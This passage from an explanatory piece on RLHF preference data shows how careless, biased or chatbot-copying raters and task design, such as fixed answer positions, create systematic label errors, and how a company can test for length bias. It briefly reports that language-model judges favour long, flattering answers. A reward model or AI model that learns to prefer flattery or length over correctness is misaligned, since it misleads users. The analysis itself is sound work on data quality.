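| Unable rater | Realises that he can't judge the pair and guesses | Trusts the answer that sounds like a doctor's |

If the programmer always clicks on the longer answer, her labels do the same damage as those of a rater who sincerely equates length with quality. A layman who knows he can't judge the digoxin pair and guesses only shrinks the margin between the two answers, as random clicking would. Fleisig and colleagues found that real spammers were less random than filtering methods assume, which is further evidence against treating carelessness as harmless noise.

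A rater who copies a chatbot's choices may be avoiding work, but her errors will reflect the chatbot's biases. Frankel and colleagues note that language models used as judges often favour long and flattering answers. If many raters copy similar chatbots, their labels will share those biases even if the raters never communicate.

A strong personal habit does less harm when other raters have the opposite one. In the opening example, 40% of raters judge by length. If half of them prefer long answers and half prefer short ones, the correct short answer wins 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 59% of the labels, the same share as if those 40% had flipped coins.

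The design of the task can also turn random errors into systematic ones. A rater who always clicks on the left favours no particular kind of answer if the software places answers at random. But if the software always puts a new model's answer on the left, that rater chooses the new model's answer every time, and the reward model learns to favour whatever distinguishes the new model's style.

Working conditions might also bias many raters in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that prolonged stress could change which answers raters prefer, but this hypothesis is untested.

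The company can look for systematic errors without knowing the raters' motives. It takes pairs with expert-verified answers and compares how often raters are right when the correct answer is longer and when it is shorter. In the example with the two workforces, the raters who judged by length were right 75% of the time when the correct answer was longer and 43% when it was shorter, while the coin-flippers were right 59% of the time in both cases. About 35 labels on each kind of pair would usually be enough to detect the gap between 75% and 43%. The company can repeat the comparison for other features, such as confident tone or agreement with the user, but only for those it thinks to test.

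The right remedy still depends on the rater's motive. A bonus might stop raters from judging answers by length to avoid reading them, but it wouldn't correct a sincere belief that longer answers are better.
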